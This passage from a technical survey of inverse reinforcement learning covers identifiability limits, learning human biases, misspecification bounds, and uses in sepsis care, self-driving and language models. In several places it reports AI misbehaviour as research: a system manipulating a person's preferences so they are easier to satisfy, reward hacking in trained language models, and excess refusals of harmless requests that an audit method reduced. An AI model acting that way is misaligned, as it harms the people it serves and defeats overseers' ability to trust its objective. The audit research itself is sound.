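The anti-rational doctor gets a reward of 1 from the safe treatment and a total of 10 from each harmed patient. The risky treatment is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, so a doctor who always picks the option with the lower reward chooses the safe one. This explanation also predicts the doctor's choices at every other level of risk. Watching the same expert in different environments can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it does not help here. An agent that competently pursued this reward would give every patient the risky treatment.

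Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A short program can compute the policy from any planner and reward that fit it, and another can build each degenerate explanation from that policy. The degenerate explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible one. The anti-rational explanation only adds two minus signs to the reasonable one, so it is about equally simple.

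These results hold for any programming language in which such steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the reasonable explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and sometimes change their minds when challenged. But even if this conjecture is wrong, the reasonable explanation would at best tie with the degenerate ones on simplicity.

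Under the theorem, an analyst can still learn values, but only with an assumption that does not come from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Maximum-likelihood IRL already makes one by treating the expert as soft-optimal. That assumption rules out the anti-rational doctor, but only because the analyst decided in advance that the doctor was trying to do well.

### Learning how people err

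One reply is to look for evidence beyond actions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet against Bob. She may want to win money and think her hand is better, or she may want Bob to win and think his is. She would call in either case, but for different reasons. If we could see how she estimated her chances, whether from the cards or from Bob's confident manner, we might be able to tell which she wanted. We would need to know what the steps in her reasoning refer to, which is much harder for a brain than for a labelled computer program.

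Another approach is to learn the planner from data, using weaker assumptions than soft-optimality. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the analyst knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. A neural network represents the planner. If some rewards are known, the algorithm first trains the network to reproduce the person's choices in those tasks, then holds it fixed and searches for rewards that explain the person's choices in the remaining tasks. If no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's choices.

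Shah and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated demonstrators in small grids. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged probabilities, and half made random errors. The table shows how much reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Method | Average over all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal demonstrator with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal person | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
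| Network, assuming random errors | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Planner starts near optimal, then learns | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Planner learns with no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. Learning it without a starting assumption failed almost completely, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is small compared with the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a network. That is true for the optimal demonstrator, but the exact planner did very badly when the demonstrator made random errors. The best method depends on how much the analyst already knows about the demonstrator's mistakes.

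Mistakes can even be informative. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan give an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward. The optimist's choice shows which reward is larger, but only to an observer who knows about the optimism. Hong and colleagues report that Chan, Critch and Dragan found that knowing the type of irrationality can make reward inference more accurate than it would be with an optimal expert.

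*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an observer can detect a bias at all. It considers a person who learns by trial and error which option works best but misperceives some of the results. Suppose a risky treatment harms 20% of patients, but a doctor fails to notice half of all harms. The doctor sees harm in only 10% of patients and will behave exactly like an attentive doctor whose patients face a 10% risk. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which doctor made them. An offline analyst who also has the patients' outcomes would know that the real risk was 20%, but could still mistake the doctor's inattention for indifference to harm.

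A person with confirmation bias discounts bad results from an option more heavily when they already favour it. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person may stay with an inferior option forever, so a longer record of their choices may only repeat the mistake. An observer who can intervene could detect the bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly and checking whether the person abandons it, as an unbiased person would. An offline analyst cannot run this test, and Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone can reveal the bias.

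### Which mistakes about the expert are harmless

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so the analyst needs to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a wrong model still gives a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Their answers for unlimited data, with no restrictions on the reward, are:

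- If the analyst assumes a strictly optimal expert, no error is harmless.
- If the analyst assumes a soft-optimal expert, only the weight on entropy can be wrong.
- If the analyst assumes a "Boltzmann-rational" expert, who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value under optimal play afterwards, only the expert's consistency can be wrong.

The Boltzmann-rational model works for a wider range of expert behavior if the analyst needs to identify only the best actions, not the full ranking. The expert's action probabilities can then take almost any values, as long as every action has a nonzero probability and the best actions are the most likely. None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, and none guarantees that the reward will transfer to a new environment.

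A wrong entropy weight can distort the recovered reward if the analyst has fixed part of the reward in advance. Suppose the doctor is twice as consistent as the analyst assumes. The log-odds of the safe treatment double from 0.8 to 1.6, and the doctor chooses it 83% of the time. Doubling every reward, to −2 for the safe treatment and −20 for harm, fits this behavior and ranks all policies correctly. But an analyst who has fixed the safe treatment's reward at −1 can explain the extra consistency only by a larger penalty for harm, C. Solving −1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × C = 1.6 gives a penalty of 14.4 instead of 10.

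An agent that maximised this reward would reject the risky drug whenever its risk was above 7.7%, but the threshold under the doctor's real reward is 11.1%. If the doctor were half as consistent as assumed, the inferred cost would be 7.8 and the threshold 14.3%. Knowing some rewards in advance removes ambiguity, but it turns a harmless error in scale into an error about how the doctor weighs one outcome against another.

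Villin and colleagues give a more reassuring result for rewards that are linear in known features. Their guarantees still hold if the expert is not exactly soft-optimal or the analyst assumes the wrong level of consistency, but with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

### When small mistakes lead to large errors

An inferred reward that is slightly wrong may be good enough, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between rewards instead of a yes-or-no test. The distance ignores differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping and scale. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. The paper proves that a tiny error in either the discount factor or the dynamics can produce a distance of at least 0.5.

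In the treatment example, suppose the doctor's discount factor is 0.91 but the analyst assumes 0.9. If the other rewards are known, the analyst infers a penalty of 1.12 for each step of harm instead of 1, a modest error. But if any reward is allowed, another perfect fit gives harm a reward of +8.9 per step and the risky prescription a reward of −18. With a discount factor of 0.9, these large rewards almost cancel, leaving the doctor's actual preference for the safe treatment. With the correct factor of 0.91, the total discounted reward for harm grows enough to make the risky treatment look better.

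Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the reward. This can happen when the expert is almost indifferent. A doctor who chooses the safe treatment 51% of the time and one who chooses it 49% of the time behave almost identically, but they rank the treatments in opposite orders. For the doctor who chooses it 69% of the time, an error of one percentage point changes the inferred penalty for harm by only about 0.26. The theorem covers the worst case over all rewards, so it does not mean every inference is this fragile.

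Hong and colleagues also begin with a worst case. For any dataset with continuous actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the analyst's model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. For example, if the data include a dose of 37.2 mg, the person could be a doctor who is unusually drawn to doses extremely close to 37.2 mg, but only under certain rewards. Because the range of doses is so narrow, this barely changes the doctor's overall behaviour, but it completely changes what the recorded dose implies about the reward. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

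They then give two conditions that prevent it. The data must have a single best-fitting reward, and the log-probability of each action must curve downwards by at least a fixed amount, c, as the reward parameters θ change. This second condition is called strong log-concavity. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) · E[ KL(π_true ‖ π_model) ]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. Under these conditions, a more accurate model of the person gives a tighter limit on the error.

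The error limit depends heavily on c. For the doctor who is twice as consistent as assumed, the real error in the cost of harm is 4.4. If the analyst knows that the cost is between 0 and 15, the formula limits the error to 5.1, which is useful. If the cost could be as high as 20, the limit rises to 12, which is larger than any error possible within that range. As the cost of harm rises, c approaches zero because the doctor makes the safe choice almost every time, which gives the analyst less information about the exact cost.

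Hong and colleagues found in their experiments that more accurate models of people's behavior led to more accurate inferred rewards. They collected landings by ten people in the Lunar Lander game and trained a clone to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then tried to infer the intended landing site using models of the player that ranged from a near-optimal pilot to the clone. The error in the inferred site fell as the model became more like the clone.

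This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number. Human values involve many trade-offs, and errors can shift from one to another. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique reward, which most real problems lack. They also object that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. The two groups' results are compatible, because a small modelling error usually does limited damage when the analyst already knows most of the reward, but can reverse the inferred preferences when the reward can take any form.

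### Why optimisation exposes errors

An inferred reward can predict behaviour well and still be dangerous to optimise. In Shah and colleagues' results for an optimal demonstrator, the planner that learned without a starting assumption predicted 72% of the demonstrator's actions in grids with new walls, compared with 64% for the planner that started near optimal. But planning with the first planner's inferred reward earned 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the second's. The first planner and its reward were both wrong, and their errors cancelled when the algorithm used them together to predict actions. A competent agent uses the reward without that planner, so the reward's error remains.

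Optimisation also magnifies ordinary errors. If the analyst's world model puts the risk of harm at twice its true value, the inferred penalty for harm is half what it should be, and the soft-optimal policy chooses the safe treatment only 47.5% of the time at the real risk. Multiplying all the rewards by 20 makes the agent optimise harder, and it then chooses the safe treatment only 12% of the time. With the correct penalty, the same change would raise that share from 69% to almost 100%. Whether harder optimisation improves or worsens decisions depends on whether the reward ranks the options correctly.

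This problem grows with the number of options an agent has. A system might choose among equally good treatments, with an independent, normally distributed error in the inferred value of each and a standard deviation of 1. The treatment that looks best out of 10 is then overrated by 1.5 on average, and the one that looks best out of 1,000 by 3.2. Model exploitation works the same way with errors in the dynamics. A test on the expert's recorded actions would miss this problem, because the system's errors did not influence which actions the expert chose. Hong and colleagues add that some environments amplify even small errors in the reward, so performance cannot be guaranteed without some knowledge of where the system will operate.

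Russell's proposal that machines should remain uncertain about preferences is partly a response to this problem. If the penalty for harm could be anywhere from 7.8 to 14.4, the system could ask a person when the risk is between 7.7% and 14.3%, where the better treatment depends on the exact penalty, and act alone otherwise. This works only if the true penalty is within the range. It also depends on normative assumptions, because a system that treated the anti-rational explanation as plausible would almost always have to ask.

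Armstrong and Mindermann also describe the risk that a system uncertain about someone's reward may find it easier to change the person than to serve them. If it can give the person new preferences that are very easy to satisfy, and assigns even a small probability to those being the person's real preferences, changing the person may have the highest expected reward. Preventing this requires an assumption about which influences on a person are legitimate, and that assumption cannot be inferred from a record of behaviour.

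### The case for imitation

Behaviour cloning avoids many of these problems because it does not need to separate what the expert wants from the expert's mistakes. The clone is the same whichever explanation of the doctor's behaviour is correct. It also doesn't search for high-reward actions, so it can't exploit an inferred reward. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), imitation works well when data are abundant and new situations resemble the old ones, and researchers have used it successfully to model highway driving.

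The table compares a clone of the original doctor with agents that maximise different inferred rewards. It shows the average true reward at three levels of risk:

| Agent | Risk 0.05 | Risk 0.2 (as in the record) | Risk 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the doctor | −0.83 | −1.25 | −2.09 |
| Maximises the true reward | −0.45 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Maximises a reward with half the true cost of harm | −0.45 | −1.80 | −1.00 |
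| Maximises the anti-rational reward | −1.00 | −1.80 | −4.50 |

The clone is neither the best nor the worst agent at any of the three levels of risk. In the original environment it does better than an agent that halves the penalty for harm, but that agent does better at the other two levels. For a hospital whose patients and drugs change little, the clone may be the safer choice, but it does not adjust if the risk rises.

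Armstrong and Mindermann list the main reasons to learn a reward instead of cloning the expert's behavior: the system may need to outperform people, work in new environments, or have an objective that people can inspect. A clone also copies the expert's errors, including choices based on a mistaken belief about risk. If the expert is a doctor who makes such errors, more demonstrations from that doctor would make the clone more exact without reducing the number of patients it harms.

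## Uses in medicine, driving and language models

Researchers have inferred rewards from hospital records and recorded driving, and more recently from the text that language models learn from or produce. The dynamics matter much more in some of these uses than in others. A patient's response to a drug is hard to predict, but when a language model adds a word to a sentence, the next state is exactly the sentence with that word added.

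### Intensive care

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) set out to learn the goals clinicians act on when they give vasopressors, which may differ from the goals they state. The method describes patients by a list of features and trains a neural network on the recorded transitions to estimate successor features, the discounted totals of those features after each action. It therefore needs neither a simulator nor a world model.

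*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) uses the first 72 hours of adult sepsis patients' records, divided into four-hour windows, with 48 indicators such as age and blood test results. It infers constraints on treatment from the clinicians' decisions, but its reward is hand-built from the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. The reward is positive when the score falls and negative when it rises. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) warns that designing clinical rewards by hand is risky because nobody knows the real reward.

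*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a 2019 study that inferred a reward for taking patients off ventilators and choosing sedative doses. The reward had three parts, covering vital signs, time on the ventilator and time off it, and seven parameters set the balance between them. A policy based on the inferred reward matched 99.6% of the clinicians' ventilation actions, and a comparison policy matched 99.7%.

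These figures are weak evidence that the reward was right. If clinicians rarely switch a ventilator on or off between decisions, a rule that never changes anything would also score close to 100%. Most of the evidence about the clinicians' trade-offs comes from the few decisions where they changed something.

### What clinical records leave out

Doctors choose treatments based partly on things that aren't in the record, such as how frail a patient looks. If these things also affect the outcome, the record gives a misleading picture of how well the treatment works, a problem called confounding.

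Suppose that half the patients in the treatment example are frail, and that the risky treatment harms 30% of frail patients and 10% of the others. The doctor can see who is frail, but the record doesn't show it. The doctor's total penalty for harm is still 10. The doctor then gives the safe treatment to 85% of frail patients and 47.5% of the others, or 66% overall. Because the risky treatment goes mainly to patients who aren't frail, it harms 14.5% of those who receive it, although it would harm 20% if everyone received it. An analyst with this record would infer a penalty of 12.7 instead of 10, and more records of the same kind would not correct the error.

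Confounding can also make doctors seem less concerned about survival than they are. They give vasopressors to very sick patients, many of whom die. If the records omit part of what made these patients so sick, a world model learned from them will attribute some of the deaths to the drug, and prescribing it will look like accepting a higher risk of death.

Each patient also has only one recorded outcome. If a patient recovers after the safe treatment, nobody knows what the risky treatment would have done. The analyst can look at similar patients who received the risky treatment, but patients with similar records may differ in ways the doctor noticed.

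This makes it difficult to test a new policy on old records, which show its results only where the clinicians made the same decisions. A 72-hour stay divided into four-hour windows contains 18 decisions. If a policy agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time, and each agreement is independent, it matches the whole course of treatment for only 15% of patients. At 80% agreement, the figure is 2%.

Hospitals also have no true reward to check the recovered one against. They record who survived, but survival rates do not show how much extra risk a clinician would accept to spare a patient another week on a ventilator.

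### Several experts and a classroom trial

Clinical records usually combine the decisions of many people, who may not share a reward. If one doctor has a penalty for harm of 20 and another has a penalty of 5, pooling equal numbers of their decisions gives an inferred penalty of 10.3, which describes neither of them. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam develops several methods for this kind of data:

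- EM-EDM alternates between grouping demonstrations that seem to share a reward and fitting a policy to each group.
- THEMES also divides each demonstration into stages, so the reward can change during a patient's stay.
- CCHAL adds demonstrations that ended badly and uses outcomes to decide how much weight each decision should get.

THEMES and CCHAL both outperformed earlier methods on three clinical datasets, but these tests were retrospective, so the policies were not used to treat patients. Judging decisions by their outcomes also makes the results vulnerable to confounding, because a patient who was sicker than the record shows may die despite good decisions.

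Islam did test one policy in live use, in a computer tutor that teaches probability. Students chose how to work on each problem, and the policy, StuEDM, overrode a choice only when it had selected a different one. Students who used StuEDM scored higher on the final test than students whose tutor used the same kinds of exercise without adapting to the student. They also did better, after adjustment for earlier test scores, than students whose tutor used a policy trained by conservative Q-learning on a much larger dataset. StuEDM overrode students' choices less than half as often as that policy did.

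This is stronger evidence than agreement with past decisions, because test scores measure something the tutor is meant to improve. But it is evidence about the policy rather than the reward. Such a trial is also much easier to run in a classroom than in an intensive care unit, since a poor choice of exercise does little harm.

Clinical notes may supply some of the reasons for treatment decisions that are missing from tables of measurements, but only those that somebody wrote down. For example, a doctor might write that they withheld a drug because the patient looked frail. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses clinical narratives to learn a reward from comparisons between courses of treatment, instead of relying on demonstrations alone.

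### Driving on public roads

Engineers usually tune a self-driving car's reward by hand, and fixing one behaviour often makes another worse. *Driving with Style* (2019) found that learned rewards produced a better driving style than rewards tuned by experts. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020), Wu, Sun and colleagues inferred rewards from real traffic data, including situations where drivers had to respond to each other.

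Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a learned reward in control of a car on the Las Vegas Strip. Their system, DriveIRL, learned from 556 hours of skilled human driving in the city, divided into 11-second scenes. They left out lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic. The system plans as follows:

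1. Generate 50 to 150 possible paths along the route, with accelerations ranging from hard braking to a moderate increase in speed.
2. Discard any path that fails a safety check. The car must be able to follow the path for one second and then brake, without coming within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle brakes hard.
3. Predict where other road users will go. Cars follow a standard formula for keeping a distance, and pedestrians keep a constant speed.
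4. Score each remaining path with the learned reward and follow the best one.

DriveIRL's world model is a set of hand-written rules. Its reward is a neural network with about 88,700 parameters, which scores features such as the time to a predicted collision and the smoothness of the ride. Training uses the 2008 maximum-entropy model, which can produce risk-seeking behaviour when outcomes are random. DriveIRL avoids that error because it predicts only one future for each path, so it also cannot weigh a small chance that another car will swerve.

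Phan-Minh and colleagues first tested the system on 3,000 recorded scenes, in which the other road users repeated their original movements:

| Driver | Collision rate | Tailgating rate |
|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety check | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| DriveIRL without safety check | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Standard car-following formula | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Constant speed | 16.1% | 16.6% |
| Human | 0% | 0% |

If the collision rates are the share of scenes with a collision, the first three rows represent about 3, 9 and 15 collisions, so the differences between them are uncertain. Some of these collisions might not happen on a real road, where other drivers would react.

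On the Strip, a trained operator sat in the car and took over where the rules required it, for example in construction zones. Without the safety check, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator also intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the check, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, with no interventions for undesired behaviour. This shows that a learned reward can work in heavy traffic, but the distances are too short to establish that it is safe. Even at the rate seen without the check, the car would have about a one in five chance of driving 6.9 miles with no such interventions.

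### Why expert driving says little about danger

Skilled drivers rarely get into dangerous situations, so their records contain very little evidence about how to handle such situations. The human drivers in the test scenes had no collisions. As with the doctor who always chooses the safe treatment, such a record can show that collisions are bad, but not how bad they are compared with braking sharply or arriving late.

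A car must also be able to recover after drifting out of position, but a driver who stays in position never demonstrates how. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore randomly shifted the car's starting position, direction and speed during training. In a smaller test of 1,000 scenes, leaving out these shifts raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Removing the time-to-collision feature raised it to 5.5%.

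The learned reward therefore depends heavily on people choosing which factors the system considers. Phan-Minh and colleagues used hand-written rules to prevent obviously unsafe driving, and learned what is harder to specify, such as how much space to leave. This division seems sensible when the demonstrations contain no accidents.

### Learning a reward from demonstration text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, treat this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added, so the dynamics are known and deterministic, and no world model has to be learned. The human demonstrations are still a fixed dataset, but an algorithm can generate as many new responses as it needs to compare with them.

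Developers usually train on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, which makes each token of the human response more likely. This is behaviour cloning. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, a group that includes several authors of Offline ML-IRL, apply the two-level maximum-likelihood method instead. For a prompt x and response y, the inner level finds the policy that maximises

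E[r(x,y;θ)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model before this training and β sets the cost of moving away from it. The solution is

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y;θ)/β)

The outer level chooses θ to make the human responses most likely. As before, the gradient raises the reward of those responses and lowers the reward of the current policy's responses. Rearranging the solution gives the reward as β log(π_θ/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If β is known, the policy therefore determines the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

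Li and colleagues tested whether this contrast helps by training on only the preferred responses from a dataset of human comparisons. The fine-tuned model gave higher probability to the rejected responses, while the models trained with a reward gave higher probability to the preferred ones. The gains on general benchmarks were modest. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average over six tests rose from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN, an earlier method that Li and colleagues show to be a special case of theirs, reached 61.02.

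Sun and van der Schaar learn the reward by training a classifier to tell good responses from worse ones. They compare responses from the same model before and after fine-tuning on the demonstrations, because these differ less in style than the demonstrations and the model's own responses do. With a larger difference in style, the classifier might learn to recognise who wrote the text, and a phrase the demonstrator often uses could get a high reward whether or not it is helpful.

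They used this reward to choose the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model. On a test of helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the chosen response to an ordinary one from the same model in 93% of cases. Compared with a reward learned from human preferences, the new reward won 32% of cases and lost 38%. On a test of harmlessness, it won 42% and lost 23%. However, GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own.

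Supervised fine-tuning also contains a reward implicitly. With known dynamics and no discounting, the soft Bellman equations give

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Summing this over a response cancels the intermediate values. If the value after the last token is zero, the total reward is the log-probability of the response plus the value of the prompt. The policy therefore determines the total, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how to divide it among tokens. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that fine-tuning is equivalent to IQ-Learn without its penalty, and chooses a baseline to obtain a reward for each token. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to ordinary fine-tuning that links the values of successive states, so that the model learns from the sequence as a whole.

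### Inferring what a trained model is optimising

The expert can also be a language model. Developers often train these models to maximise a reward learned from human judgements, but a model may earn that reward without doing what people want, which is called reward hacking. Inferring a model's objective from its outputs might reveal this.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, then inferred rewards from the results. The inferred rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly as toxic or not. But the method learned from examples already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so the researchers had supplied that distinction in advance.

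Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight rewards that classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They see this as a strength, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. It is a problem, however, for an auditor who wants to know what the model is optimising.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimated a distribution over rewards and updated it over five rounds of data, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they retrained the original model with the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing broken, evasive text. Retraining with rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as using the true reward. For helpfulness, a subtler goal, the inferred reward ranked pairs of responses correctly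 only about 73% of the time.

The distribution over rewards narrowed as more data arrived, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the reward was becoming identifiable. But they considered only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed text features. A narrow distribution shows that the data have ruled out most rewards of this kind, and the true reward may not be such a sum.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's responses before and after training. They assume that training multiplied the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward, up to scale. If a set contains one response from the trained model and several from the original, the probability that response i is the trained one is

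exp R(x,y_i) / Σ exp R(x,y_j)

The original probabilities cancel, so the algorithm only needs to learn to pick out the trained model's response. Beigi and colleagues tested this on five known reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. Models retrained with the inferred rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originally trained models, where 50% would mean they were equally good.

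This check is much better than any the clinical studies could make. The researchers then divided the inferred reward into features and penalised those that were unusually active in examples of reward hacking. In one test, this cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. To find the features, they needed examples of the hacking, typically 100 to 500. The method can explain faults that people have already noticed, but it may miss others, especially those that appear only on prompts the auditor did not try.

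All three studies examine responses to prompts, where the next state is always known because it is the existing text plus the new token. When a model browses the web or runs programs, the next state also depends on what a website returns or what a command does, which the model may predict wrongly. These predictions matter as much as the doctor's belief about the risk of harm. If an agent deletes a file, its goal may have been to remove the file, or it may have wrongly predicted that a backup existed, and the deletion alone does not show which.
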